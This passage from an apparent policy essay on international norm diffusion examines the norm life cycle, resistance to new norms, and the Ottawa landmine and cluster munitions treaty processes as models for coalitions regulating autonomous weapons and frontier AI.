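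Defenders of forum-shifting reply that weaker states gain control of the agenda. In *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, Alter and Meunier conclude from studies of several fields that overlapping institutions sometimes help powerful states and sometimes help weaker ones and campaign groups. Helfer's work on what happened after TRIPS is the main example of forum-shifting helping the weaker side. After losing in the WTO, developing countries raised the issue of patents in other bodies, such as the World Health Organization, where public health came first. They then used the resulting statements to argue for exceptions back in the trade talks.

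In 2001 the strategy seemed to have worked for developing countries. WTO members meeting in Doha declared that TRIPS should not stop governments from protecting public health. The declaration was broader than either the United States or the European Union wanted. Drezner treats this as a temporary exception. The United States then put stricter patent rules into bilateral trade deals, and in 2006 the charity Oxfam concluded that little had changed. Developing countries had won the declaration, but they could not stop a stronger state from shifting the forum again.

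In *Race to the Bottom?*, Pratt (2018) offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. When a state can satisfy expectations by joining either of two institutions, forum-shopping tends to reduce how much states change their policies. The effect differs when the institutions do different jobs. A coalition's AI treaty would be weaker if governments could get the same credit for signing a vague code of conduct instead.

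Drezner's argument is strongest where a single set of rules already binds the powerful, because a second forum then lets them escape those rules. No such rules exist for autonomous weapons or frontier AI. The United States already has a veto in a consensus body, so weaker states lose little by opening a second forum, and they gain the power to decide what the draft covers and when to vote on it. Drezner's point about expertise is harder to answer. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that governments have added AI to the agendas of existing organisations and created new bodies for it, but only a few states take part continuously in the most important ones. Another forum would add to the meetings that the other states have to staff.

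## How new norms spread among states

A treaty among willing states does more good if other governments later adopt its standard, including some that never join. The best-known account of how this happens is the norm life cycle, which Finnemore and Sikkink put together in 1998 from other scholars' research, with most of their examples from women's rights and the laws of war. In their account, a norm first emerges in a few countries. Many norms get no further, but if a critical mass of states adopts one, it reaches a tipping point and cascades through most of the others. In the final stage, internalization, the norm becomes so ordinary that governments stop discussing it.

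### From a campaign to a habit

The rule that armies must spare medics and the wounded goes back largely to Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker changed by his experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promoted the rule through the first Geneva Convention. Commanders at the time treated captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war, so Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade them that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims.

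Finnemore and Sikkink argue that norms emerge through persuasion by norm entrepreneurs like Dunant. They doubt that self-interest can explain why people take this work on, and point instead to empathy, altruism and commitment to an idea. Much of the work is choosing words. Campaigners against "female circumcision" made little progress, because the term recalled male circumcision, which many people value. They did much better once they called the practice mutilation and presented it as violence against women, which tied it to established human rights.

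An entrepreneur also needs an organisational platform from which to reach governments. Dunant built one for the purpose. Others work through a standing body such as the World Bank, which has leverage over poor countries but also its own priorities. The Bank's economists resisted norms about fighting poverty because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. Campaign networks can rarely coerce powerful states. A platform mainly gives these networks information and a way to get it to journalists and officials.

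In most cases, states write an emerging norm into a treaty or the rules of an international organisation before it cascades. This settles what counts as a violation and helps governments coordinate their response, as they did when they imposed near-universal sanctions on Iraq after the Gulf War. But a cascade can start without such formal rules, as it did for women's suffrage. Latin American governments set up an Inter-American Commission of Women in 1928, yet suffrage spread there in much the same way as in regions with no similar body.

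After the tipping point, governments start to adopt the norm even when nobody at home is pressing them to. Finnemore and Sikkink call the mechanism socialization. States that already follow the norm praise those that adopt it and criticise those that do not, sometimes adding rewards or sanctions. Campaigners and international organisations keep pressing governments too.

Holdouts adopt a norm partly to be seen as legitimate. A "rogue state" loses trust abroad, and its citizens may think less of a government that other countries condemn. A government may also conform just to show that it belongs, and its leaders may want esteem from others and self-esteem. The evidence for conformity and esteem comes largely from psychology, including experiments in which people made false statements to avoid disagreeing with a group. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that generalising from individuals to states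 is difficult.

If legitimation matters this much, governments that are unsure of their standing should be the most eager to adopt new norms. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research by Amy Gurowitz, who found Japan more open than Germany to international norms on refugees because it felt insecure about its role as a political leader. A confident major power should feel less of this pressure, which would make it harder for a coalition to influence the United States or China.

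Norms become internalized through habit and professional training. The Red Cross helps states teach soldiers the laws of war as part of their training. As trained professionals fill ministries and international organisations, policy increasingly reflects what their professions value. Repeated cooperation on technical matters can have a similar effect by building trust that people later take for granted. An internalized norm is powerful and hard to detect because few people still debate it, as with women's right to vote.

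### The tipping point and the suffrage figures

Finnemore and Sikkink offer the tentative hypothesis that tipping rarely occurs before one-third of the world's states have adopted a norm. It also matters whether critical states are among the adopters. France and Britain both produced landmines, and Finnemore and Sikkink think their decision to back the ban in 1997 may have contributed to the cascade. A state can also be critical because of its moral stature, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. A cascade needs some critical states but not all of them, and the landmine ban spread without the United States.

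Finnemore and Sikkink propose treating a treaty's entry into force as a rough sign that a critical mass of states has accepted its norm. This is a weak measure, because if negotiators require only a few ratifications, the norm will seem to have reached critical mass earlier than it did.

Women's suffrage provides their fullest evidence. *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan, 1997), which studied 133 countries from 1890 to 1990, is the source of the figures. The count starts in 1848 with the Seneca Falls Convention, a women's rights meeting in the United States. Twenty states, roughly a third of all states at the time, had adopted women's suffrage by 1930, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. The pace rose about tenfold, from one country every four years to more than two a year. But hardly any women could vote in national elections in 1880,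 so including the decades before then lowers the earlier average. If the count starts in 1890 instead, the increase is about fivefold.

The reasons for adoption changed as well. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, no country gave women the vote before 1930 without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but some did afterwards. Ramirez and colleagues likewise found that national politics mattered less and international links more as the century went on.

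New Zealand, Australia and Finland, none of them great powers, adopted women's suffrage first, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later. This might encourage a coalition of middle powers, but a limit on frontier AI would do much less if the United States or China ignored it. No single holdout could defeat the purpose of women's suffrage, because women in New Zealand could vote whether or not American women could.

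Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, counts more than thirty countries with equal suffrage by 1930, rather than twenty, partly because the list includes countries that became part of the Soviet Union. If twenty states were a third of the world's total in 1930, only about sixty existed then, but 68 had adopted suffrage by 1950. Some of the later adopters must therefore have been new states, so the acceleration did not come only from established governments changing their minds.

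Conquerors or colonial powers imposed women's suffrage in 28 percent of the countries that have it. *How Norms Die* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2017) also emphasizes the role of power. It counts women's suffrage among the norms that the two world wars changed, and credits Britain's campaign against the slave trade with ending a long-accepted practice.

In another 44 percent of countries, some men already had the vote and women gained it later. Teele explains these cases mainly by competition between parties, whose leaders backed reform when they expected women to vote for them. Conservatives in Chile, for example, expected to gain from the Catholic Church's influence over women. Teele also thinks women's movements were essential, since they put suffrage on the agenda and could help mobilise the new voters. But there are no good figures comparing the size of these movements across countries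 over time, so the claim that every early adopter faced strong pressure at home is hard to check.

Since 1950, every new constitution that has given men the vote has given it to women on the same terms, a pattern that does look like internalization.

### Which norms spread

Finnemore and Sikkink collect several hypotheses about why some norms spread more easily than others. Clear and specific norms should do better than vague or complicated ones, as should norms that have survived earlier challenges or that successful countries already hold. It helps if a new norm resembles an old one. The ban on chemical weapons, for instance, drew strength from an existing prohibition on poison. Wars and depressions can also open the way for new norms by discrediting the ideas of the losing side.

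Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink make the most specific claim about how a norm's content affects its spread. They argue that norms spread easily across cultures if they promise legal equality of opportunity or protect vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm, especially when the chain from cause to harm is short. This could explain why campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while the temperance movement, which many of the same people organised, did not. The political scientist Richard Price is sceptical of explanations based on the nature of the harm. He argues that states singled out chemical weapons even though they are no more terrible than other weapons.

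Keck and Sikkink's argument fits landmines very well and frontier AI less well. A mine injures the person who steps on it. Harm from an AI model may depend on a user, several companies and a series of later events, so campaigners would have more trouble showing who caused it.

Finnemore and Sikkink suspect that norms now spread faster. Women's suffrage took eighty years to emerge as a norm and another forty to cascade, whereas the norm opposing violence against women went from emergence to cascade in under twenty. They acknowledge that the evidence is inconclusive.

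### What the life cycle does not explain

Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that nobody had yet explained why norms tip or given criteria for predicting where and when they will. An observer can therefore recognise a tipping point only after the cascade has begun. A coalition with sixty supporters cannot tell from the theory whether it is about to win or has reached its limit.

The one-third figure is also weak because it comes from norms that succeeded. To test it, we would also need to know how many norms reached a third of all states and then stalled. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, criticises this kind of selection bias across the field. The effort to prevent an arms race in outer space is one example of a stall. It has been on the UN General Assembly's agenda since 1981, and the annual resolution on it wins near-universal support, but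 states have never begun to negotiate the proposed ban on weapons in space.

This does not refute Finnemore and Sikkink, who say only that norms rarely tip before a third of states adopt them, and who could point out that the leading space power opposes the ban. But the idea of a critical state can become circular, because its supporters can always name a missing critical state when a norm fails and say that unanimity was unnecessary when a norm succeeds without one. Avoiding this requires listing the critical states beforehand, which is easier for frontier AI than for most subjects because so few countries have leading developers.

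Counting a norm's supporters does not establish whether they have changed their conduct. Countries that adopted women's suffrage changed their laws, and women then voted, but a country may vote for a General Assembly resolution and change nothing. States can also stop following an established norm while still formally supporting it. Petersohn finds that companies have increasingly sold combat services since 2013, although states have not revised the norm against mercenaries. Governments that buy these services pretend to comply, and other governments go along with the pretence because enforcing the norm would be burdensome and admitting that they had failed to enforce it would hurt their reputations.

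### Organised resistance

The norm life cycle model includes a term for people who promote a norm but none for those who try to stop it, whom Bloomfield calls "antipreneurs". Antipreneurs defend the existing rules, which gives them a considerable advantage where those rules are well entrenched. Not every opponent is a pure antipreneur, and Bloomfield describes a range of roles, including the "competitor entrepreneur" and the "creative resister".

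*Contesting the heavens* (Bower and Lantis, 2023) uses the idea to explain how the United States has resisted limits on space weapons since 2000. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit but not conventional ones. In 2002 China and Russia proposed banning all weapons there, mainly because they feared that American missile defences would one day include interceptors in space. American diplomats replied that there was "simply no problem in outer space for arms control to solve". In the Conference on Disarmament, a UN negotiating forum that works by consensus, they secured a programme of work that let governments discuss the subject but not negotiate on it.

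Denial became harder in 2007, when China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile and left more than 3,500 pieces of trackable debris. In February 2008, the United States shot down one of its own failed satellites. China and Russia introduced a full draft treaty that month, and American officials switched to attacking the text. They argued that it did not properly define a space weapon, did not cover missiles fired from the ground, and had no binding means of verification. They also called verification unrealistic and rejected the sponsors' offer to negotiate it later. After China and Russia revised the draft in 2014, the United States still declined to suggest any wording it could accept.

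Alongside these objections, the United States began to support voluntary measures. In April 2022 it promised not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, which it had not done since 2008. Bower and Lantis see this promise as a concession designed to draw support away from a binding treaty. The American proposal in November 2026 for a non-binding text on autonomous weapons can be read the same way.

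Bower and Lantis are persuasive about tactics but may discount the American arguments too quickly. China's 2007 test used a ground-launched missile, the kind of threat the United States said the draft neglected. They also count denial, detailed criticism, silence and concession as resistance, so almost any response short of accepting new limits would qualify. They say that an American proposal to change the existing rules would be evidence against their theory. The 2022 promise comes fairly close to such a proposal, yet they treat it as a modest step.

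China and Russia could have taken their draft to a body that decides by vote, but they kept it in the Conference on Disarmament to preserve their own vetoes. The case therefore shows how well blocking works against opponents who refuse to shift forums, and is less informative about a coalition willing to leave.

### Dispute and decay

States keep arguing about norms after they have accepted them. Wiener (2020), in *The Concept of Contestation of Norms*, calls this contestation, which can mean objecting to how others apply a norm or to a breach of it. Wiener stresses that people both make norms and are influenced by them. Governments can agree on a broad principle but disagree about the specific standard that follows from it. In the talks on autonomous weapons, for example, they accept humanitarian law but dispute whether it is enough.

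Even very old rules can be disputed. Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's ambassador to the UN at the time of the 2003 Iraq war, told a British inquiry that international law has no supreme court, so lawyers can reach many different opinions about whether a war is legal (Stimmer, *The Politics of International Norms*).

States may dispute a norm even when it is strong. Duck of Minerva's *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms* argues that authoritarian great powers often attack human rights norms because they cannot ignore them, and that even an attack confirms that the norm exists. This seems right for norms that already have some force. The argument applies less well to new proposals, because a government may fight a draft just to stop it from becoming a norm.

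The original life cycle stops at internalization, but some norms lose ground. *Norm internalisation revisited* (García Iommi, 2020) adds regression as a fourth stage. *Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn, 2016) concludes from six case studies that a norm is in danger when its challengers are stronger than its defenders. States can then reinterpret a vague norm so that it covers less, but if the norm is precise and circumstances are changing, they abandon it because they cannot reinterpret it.

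That finding is in tension with the advice to make norms clear and specific. Precision may help a norm spread but later make it more fragile. A cap on the computing power used to train an AI model could have this problem, because it would be very precise and the technology changes quickly.

Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, reply that scholars have declared norms dead too often. They re-examine the norms against torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the norm that states should declare war formally. In their view, states modified or replaced these norms, or the norms became obsolete, but none simply disappeared, and a norm can survive a great deal of non-compliance. But they count a norm as dead only if it ceases to exist "in any form", which is a very strict test. A norm that survives with large new exceptions may be of little use to a coalition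 that wants to reduce harm.

How a government breaks a norm may matter as much as how often. In *death to norms* (Duck of Minerva, 2012), the political scientist Charli Carpenter discusses Ryder McKeown's work on American interrogation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. McKeown argues that the Bush administration not only violated the norm against torture but also tried to redraw its limits. If so, Carpenter reasons, a government that breaks a rule and denies it may do less damage than one that openly claims the right to break it. Carpenter was not convinced that the torture norm was dying, since McKeown relied heavily on American public apathy and had little evidence of how other governments reacted.

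### Signs of each stage

Researchers judge a norm's strength by several measures, often in combination. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) lists a norm's legal character, how far institutions have taken it up, whether states implement and comply with it, and how far they agree on it.

| Stage | Who is adopting the norm | What opponents do | What happens after a violation |
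|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Mostly states with active campaigns at home | Ignore the proposal or deny that there is a problem | Campaigners protest, but few governments react |
| Cascade | States with no strong campaign at home, including some critical states | Justify themselves or offer partial steps | Many governments criticise the violator, and some may impose penalties |
| Internalization | New states, as a matter of course | Rarely question the norm | The violator hides or denies what it did |
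| Regression | Few new states, while some existing supporters claim exceptions | Openly assert a right to break the norm | Other governments let it pass |

Silence about a norm is the hardest sign to interpret. Governments may have stopped discussing the norm because they all follow it or because they no longer care, and an observer may not know which until a government breaks it.

A rule on autonomous weapons shows signs of both emergence and cascade. The United States justifies its opposition and has offered a voluntary text, as governments tend to do once a norm has some force. But it also says that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits, which is closer to denying the problem. The evidence of a cascade would be stronger if a government with an advanced weapons programme accepted strict limits on it without much domestic campaigning.

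## How the landmine ban was negotiated outside the stalled talks

The Mine Ban Treaty went from a surprise proposal in October 1996 to an agreed text in September 1997. Its supporters had first tried to get a ban through the CCW, but those talks produced only rules on how armies could use landmines.

The campaign began with groups that treated the injured. In 1991 the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and Medico International, a German medical charity, decided to build an international movement against antipersonnel mines. They and four other organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. By 1999 it had more than 1,400 member groups in about 90 countries, according to Rutherford's *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (2000).

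### Weaker rules from the CCW

The CCW had included a protocol on landmines since 1980, but by 1995 only 52 states had joined. France asked for a review. The first session, in Vienna in autumn 1995, ended without agreement. The parties agreed on a revised text, Amended Protocol II, in Geneva on 3 May 1996.

The new protocol made whoever laid mines responsible for removing them when the fighting ended. A technical annex described which mines were acceptable, so armies could keep using those. The protocol's definition also had a gap, because it covered mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. The Red Cross feared that a government would claim some other primary purpose for a weapon that plainly worked as an antipersonnel mine.

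More than 40 states already wanted a complete ban. Russia, India, China and the United States said they still needed mines, and under the consensus rule any one of them could keep a ban out of the protocol. As the conference closed, Canada's delegation announced that it would host a separate meeting for states that supported a ban.

### A deadline that needed nobody's consent

Fifty governments took part in that meeting, held in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996, and another 24 observed. The United States was a full participant, while Russia, India and Pakistan were observers. The participants adopted a declaration committing them to work for a treaty at the "earliest possible date", as Maresca (2009) records. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended the closing speech by inviting every government to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign the treaty.

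The other governments had no warning. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, note that only about 50 had publicly backed a total ban, and that most observers thought Amended Protocol II was the strictest agreement achievable. (Both worked for the Red Cross and took part in the final talks as members of its delegation.) If Axworthy had asked the conference to agree on the date, a reluctant state could have blocked it. Because he invited governments instead, a state that objected could only stay away.

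Austria circulated a first draft within weeks, and a core group of governments from several regions began meeting informally to plan the next steps. Objectors had less influence because one sympathetic government wrote the draft and decided how to respond to comments. In February 1997, 111 governments discussed the draft in Vienna. Austria then dropped the word "primarily" from the definition, although the meeting had been about evenly split on whether to change the wording.

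In December 1996 the United States sponsored a General Assembly resolution urging states to conclude a ban, which passed by 157 votes to none with ten abstentions. In January it decided to pursue the ban only in the Conference on Disarmament, where Russia and China were members. Mexico then used the conference's consensus rule to block an attempt to put landmines on the agenda. *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) cites sources close to Canada who said that its government wanted the deadlock to last until the Ottawa text was ready, even while Canadian diplomats spoke in favour of taking up the subject in the conference. In August the conference's coordinator on landmines confirmed that the conference would wait.

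Brussels hosted the last preparatory meeting in June 1997. Of the 156 states that came, 97 signed a declaration calling for a comprehensive ban on using, stockpiling, producing and transferring the mines. States that supported the declaration could vote as full participants in the final negotiations in Oslo that September, and the rest could attend as observers.

Finnemore and Sikkink hypothesize that norms rarely tip before a third of states adopt them. About a quarter of the world's states backed a ban in October 1996, and about half signed in Brussels eight months later. This growth fits the hypothesis, but the deadline may have mattered as much as the number of supporters, because it forced undecided governments to choose.

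### Oslo and the two-thirds rule

Norway took its rules of procedure from the 1977 talks on updating the Geneva Conventions. If delegates could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide. Velin counts 90 full participants and 32 observers. With all 90 voting, a change to the Austrian draft needed 60 votes, so 31 votes against would defeat the change.

The United States joined on 18 August, two weeks before the talks opened. In the CCW it could have blocked a ban alone, but the Oslo draft already contained the ban, so the United States needed a majority to change it. African states, several among the most heavily mined countries in the world, were determined to refuse exceptions. Velin's list includes 26 African states, so they needed only a few allies to defeat any amendment.

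The chairman, South African ambassador Jacob Selebi, judged where the majority stood and moved on, and nobody called a vote. Delegates proposed at least 57 amendments, but the conference still finished early.

### What the United States asked for

President Bill Clinton later spoke of two American requests, but Rutherford lists five, which the delegation presented as a single take-it-or-leave-it package. Leklem's *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty* gives some of the details.

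| American request | Intended effect | What the treaty did |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for Korea | Allow mines in support of a UN command where an armistice is in force | No exception |
| Narrower definition | Keep antitank systems that also scatter antipersonnel mines | Banned those antipersonnel mines |
| Delay | Wait until most producers and users had ratified, or defer parts of the treaty for nine years | Required 40 ratifications from any states, with no deferral |
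| Stronger verification | More exchange of information and more fact-finding | Annual reports, and fact-finding missions if a majority of members agree |
| Right to withdraw in an emergency | Let a state that was attacked use mines again | Withdrawal on six months' notice, but not while the state is at war |

The proposal to wait for the producers to join would have given the countries that made and used mines a collective veto over the treaty's entry into force, after the coalition had spent a year trying to get away from vetoes.

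The White House's *Remarks by the President on Land Mines* (1997) give Clinton's case against signing the treaty. He said that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a million North Koreans stationed 27 miles from Seoul, and that the mines in Korea were meant to slow an invasion until reinforcements came. Those mines lay in marked areas with no villages. The antipersonnel mines in American antitank systems destroyed themselves after a short time, and in thousands of tests only one had done so late, by an hour. Clinton also thought the treaty unfair because it let other countries fit their antitank mines with devices that explode when someone tampers with them, but did not let the United States protect its antitank mines by scattering separate antipersonnel mines around them.

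The American negotiators tried to close that gap by proposing that an antipersonnel mine "near" an antitank mine count as one of the permitted devices. One negotiator told Velin that this was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow".

Clinton was probably right that these mines hurt few civilians. Rutherford, who had testified for the ban in the Senate, agrees that mixed systems were not a main cause of the casualties. The coalition's reasons for refusing had more to do with other states. Venezuela, for instance, wanted to reserve the right to use mines when its security was seriously threatened, and almost any army could say the same. The American senator Patrick Leahy, the ban's main supporter in Congress, argued that a treaty meant to stigmatise a weapon could not hold different nations to different standards. Delegates also doubted that concessions to the Americans would achieve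 much, because China and Russia would stay out of any clear ban regardless.

The coalition was more flexible about timing. Austria's first draft gave states one year to destroy their stockpiles and five to clear their minefields. The final text allows four years for stockpiles and ten for minefields, and badly affected countries can ask for extensions. According to Maslen and Herby, delegates even considered a general transition period, which would have let any state delay carrying out the treaty for a set time. They dropped the idea because the United States did not think the version on offer was enough for it to join early.

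On 16 September the American delegation asked for 24 more hours to find support. Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, phoned Clinton about dropping every demand except a long deferral, which the campaigners denounced. The next day the head of the delegation, Eric Newsom, announced that the effort had failed, and the other delegates approved the text, RFE/RL (1997) reported from Oslo. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* reported that 89 countries adopted the treaty, which matches Velin's 90 participants minus the United States.

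The coalition chose a rule without exceptions over the membership of the United States, which had offered to stop using these mines by 2006. Whether that was the right choice depends on how the United States and the other states that did not join behaved afterwards.

### How many states signed

The treaty opened for signature in Ottawa on 3 December 1997. *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (2009) reports 122 signatures over that day and the next, and the political scientist Adam Bower uses the same number. Maslen and Herby count 121 governments at the ceremony. Rutherford writes that 122 states joined Belgium in signing, which would make 123. The counts probably differ because each author stopped counting at a different time, or because of careless wording.

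Finnemore and Sikkink wrongly say that 124 states ratified the treaty. They probably took that number from a count of signatures made after the signing ceremony. According to Maslen and Herby, 124 states had signed the treaty by the end of April 1998, but only 11 had ratified it. Three of those, Canada, Ireland and Mauritius, had ratified it at the ceremony.

Some negotiators wanted a low threshold for entry into force so that the ban would take effect soon. Others thought that even 40 ratifications were too few for a treaty that took a weapon away from armies. They settled on 40, with the treaty to take effect on the first day of the sixth month after the month of the fortieth ratification. The fortieth came in September 1998, and the ban became binding on its members on 1 March 1999.

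### How campaigners changed the argument

Procedure explains how the coalition got round the objectors, but not why so many governments wanted a ban. Rutherford writes that as late as 1994 every state agreed that landmines were legal. In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), Richard Price attributes much of the change to campaigners, who supplied information, built networks across borders, linked the ban to rules governments already accepted, and made defenders of mines justify themselves.

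Campaigners first had to move the issue away from defence ministries, so they presented mines as a humanitarian crisis, using evidence from the places where they worked. A 1991 study of Cambodia found more than 30,000 amputees, or about one in every 280 people. Red Cross hospitals needed more than twice as much blood for mine injuries as for the average war wound. Survivors spoke at conferences and before parliaments, and Rutherford thinks their stories did more than anything else to win attention so quickly. Once governments saw mines as a humanitarian problem, aid agencies and doctors had as good a claim to be heard as generals. Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands each put a campaigner on their official delegation in Oslo.

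Some of the mine estimates that most helped the campaign were wrong. An early estimate put 35 million mines in Afghanistan. Someone later cut this to a round 10 million, which would still have required Soviet forces to lay 3,000 a day for nine years. Estimates for the Gulf War fell from 9 million to 1.7 million after a survey. Journalists and officials repeated such figures without checking them, and hardly anyone challenged them until the last months before the signing. The exaggeration did not discredit the campaign because the injuries were real and numerous, but it could discredit a movement whose victims were harder to find.

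Price calls attaching a new norm to an old one "grafting". The laws of war already required armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers, and to refrain from attacks whose harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Campaigners argued that mines break both rules, because civilians and soldiers alike set them off, and because a commander cannot weigh the likely harm when the explosion may come years later. On this view, the ban just spelled out what existing law implied.

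Robert Sherman, an American arms control official, answered that shells and bombs do not distinguish between children and soldiers either. This is a fair reply to the first half of the argument, but it does not address the delay. Sherman conceded that, unlike other weapons, mines keep causing casualties long after a war.

Governments only partly accepted the link between the ban and the existing rule against indiscriminate weapons. Austria's first draft said that states were prohibiting mines because of their indiscriminate effects. Some delegations disliked the implication that they had been breaking the law for decades, and the next draft contained a simple promise never to use mines. In Oslo, the United States and Britain tried to stop the preamble from citing the principle of distinguishing civilians from combatants as a reason for the ban, but they failed.

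Armies do not normally have to justify keeping a legal weapon, but Price argues that campaigners reversed the burden of proof and made defenders of mines show that they needed them. To do this, the campaign sought military allies. In March 1996 the Red Cross published a study, endorsed by senior officers from nine countries, which concluded that the humanitarian consequences of mines far outweighed their military utility. In April, fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the Gulf War coalition, signed a full-page letter to Clinton in the *New York Times*. Campaigners needed only enough doubt among soldiers to stop defence ministries from settling the question on their own authority, not proof that mines were useless.

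Clinton's remarks of September 1997 show the reversal. Before explaining the refusal to sign, he described how many mines the United States had destroyed and how much it had spent on clearing others. But neither this pressure nor public support guaranteed a signature. In a 1996 Gallup poll across 21 countries, 83 percent of Russians, 82 percent of Indians and 60 percent of Americans wanted their government to join a ban, but none of the three governments did.

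### Why it worked

Rutherford's explanation is that campaigners put the issue on the agenda and controlled how governments saw it, but the article admits that any claim that states signed for this reason is hypothetical. There are several other explanations, each stronger on a different part of the story.

The end of the Cold War helps explain why the ban came when it did. It gave aid workers access to mined countries that had been closed to them, and it left arms control diplomats with little else to negotiate. It also loosened alliances. Every NATO member except Turkey and the United States signed the treaty, as did every former member of the Warsaw Pact except Russia. Such a split is hard to imagine in 1985. But the Cold War's end made room for many causes, and Rutherford points out that governments continued to neglect some of them, such as child soldiers.

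The low military value of mines better explains who signed. By March 1999, only 2 of 35 states in the Americas had not signed, compared with 21 of 35 in the Asia-Pacific region and 12 of 17 in the Middle East and North Africa. Governments that expected to fight on their own borders kept their mines. Sceptics of international norms conclude that the treaty recorded what states were already willing to do.

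The low military value of landmines seems to have made the campaign for a ban winnable, but it does not seem to explain the ban by itself. Mines were no more useful in 1987 than in 1997, yet nobody was negotiating a ban in 1987. Angola and Mozambique had fought long wars with mines and still pressed for a treaty without exceptions. Low military value is also the condition that frontier AI is least likely to meet, if the United States and China regard the technology as vital to their security.

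Individual leaders clearly mattered, though it is hard to say how much. Axworthy took a risk few foreign ministers would have taken. South Africa under Nelson Mandela banned mines in February 1997, and other African governments followed. In Britain, Diana, Princess of Wales, visited Angola in January 1997 and called for a ban while the government still opposed one. The Labour Party had already promised a ban in its election programme, but when it took office in May it at first reserved the right to use mines in exceptional circumstances. Rutherford credits Diana and the British charities with closing that loophole. The American case suggests that leadership has limits. Leahy had able campaign allies and early success, including an export ban that the Senate extended by 100 votes to none, but he could not overcome the military's objections over Korea.

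Whether the treaty was more than a promise by states with nothing to give up depends mostly on the former producers. Of the twelve biggest producers and exporters of the previous thirty years, eight signed and stopped production, including Britain, France, Italy and Belgium. Their factories had supplied many of the mines already in the ground. Clinton complained that none of the major producers had been in Oslo, which was true of Russia, China, India and Pakistan, at least as voting participants. The eight that signed ended a real trade, though they probably lost little security, since most of them no longer expected to need mines at home.

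Austria was already on its second draft of the treaty when Labour won the British election in May 1997, so Britain's support did not start the process. But until then Britain and the United States had held much the same position, and the change meant that the Americans went to the Oslo negotiations without the backing of their closest ally.

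## Repeating the method: cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

After the landmine ban, coalitions used much the same method against cluster munitions and then nuclear weapons. Both times, talks in a body that required consensus had stalled, and a few governments organised conferences elsewhere with help from campaigners and the Red Cross. They presented the weapon as a humanitarian problem and agreed on a treaty without the United States, Russia or China. The two cases differed in what the coalitions conceded to American allies and, above all, in how much governments relied on the weapon.

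### From Lebanon to Dublin

A cluster munition scatters explosive submunitions, often hundreds, over a wide area. Submunitions that fail to explode can kill civilians years later, much as mines do. Israel used the weapons on a large scale in southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006, and that November around 30 countries pressed the CCW's review conference to act. The conference agreed only to further expert discussions. On its last day Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced a separate conference in Oslo.

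Forty-nine states met in February 2007 to discuss a ban on cluster munitions, according to *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie 2008), a detailed history that is openly sympathetic to the ban. Forty-six of them, including Britain, France and Germany, promised to complete a treaty by the end of 2008 banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Governments with very different ideas of what to ban could accept that phrase, and they spent the next fifteen months arguing over which weapons it covered.

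Attendance grew to 68 states in Lima in May 2007 and 138 in Vienna in December. Many of the newcomers were developing countries that had suffered from the weapons, and some did not belong to the CCW.

The United States joined the landmine talks late, in 1997, and asked for exceptions. It stayed away from the cluster munitions talks, where its allies made many of the requests for exceptions. Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, Japan and Britain were among a loose group of states that called themselves "like-minded". They wanted to keep some of their own weapons, to have a transition period, and to protect their soldiers from prosecution when fighting alongside Americans. A larger group, which included Costa Rica, Indonesia and Lebanon and which the organisers nicknamed the "teetotallers", opposed them and wanted a ban with no exceptions.

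Meanwhile, the Oslo talks had prompted the CCW to act. In June 2007 the United States announced its support for negotiations there, and in November the parties agreed to "negotiate a proposal". Borrie doubts they would have gone even that far without the rival process. Morse and Keohane would expect this response to outside competition, but the CCW adapted very little. In January 2008 its one-page working definition of a cluster munition contained 40 square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and more than 50 possible permutations.

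The Oslo organisers avoided that kind of text. Their chairs revised the draft themselves, based on their judgement of the balance of opinion. In Wellington in February 2008, the US allies pushed hard to insert their own proposals. The chair, New Zealand's ambassador Don MacKay, refused to negotiate wording before the final conference in Dublin and put their ideas in a separate compendium. The draft treaty went to Dublin as the "basic proposal". If the conference had voted, the allies would have needed a two-thirds majority to change it.

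On 30 May 2008, 107 governments adopted the cluster munitions treaty without a vote, and 94 signed it in Oslo that December. It needed 30 ratifications to enter into force, ten fewer than the landmine treaty, and did so on 1 August 2010. By 2026 it had 112 parties, according to Wikipedia's *Convention on Cluster Munitions*.

### Which weapons the ban leaves out

The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) defines the weapon as a conventional munition that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It bans everything within the definition, so states bargained over what to exclude. They had little trouble excluding mines, which already had their own treaties, and munitions that release only smoke or flares, produce electronic effects, or are designed exclusively for air defence.

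The hard case was the modern weapon with a few explosive submunitions that find their own targets. The treaty exempts such a weapon from its ban only if it has all five of the following features.

| Required feature | Danger it is meant to reduce |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | Explosions across a wide area, and many duds left behind |
| Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms | The use of large numbers of small bomblets |
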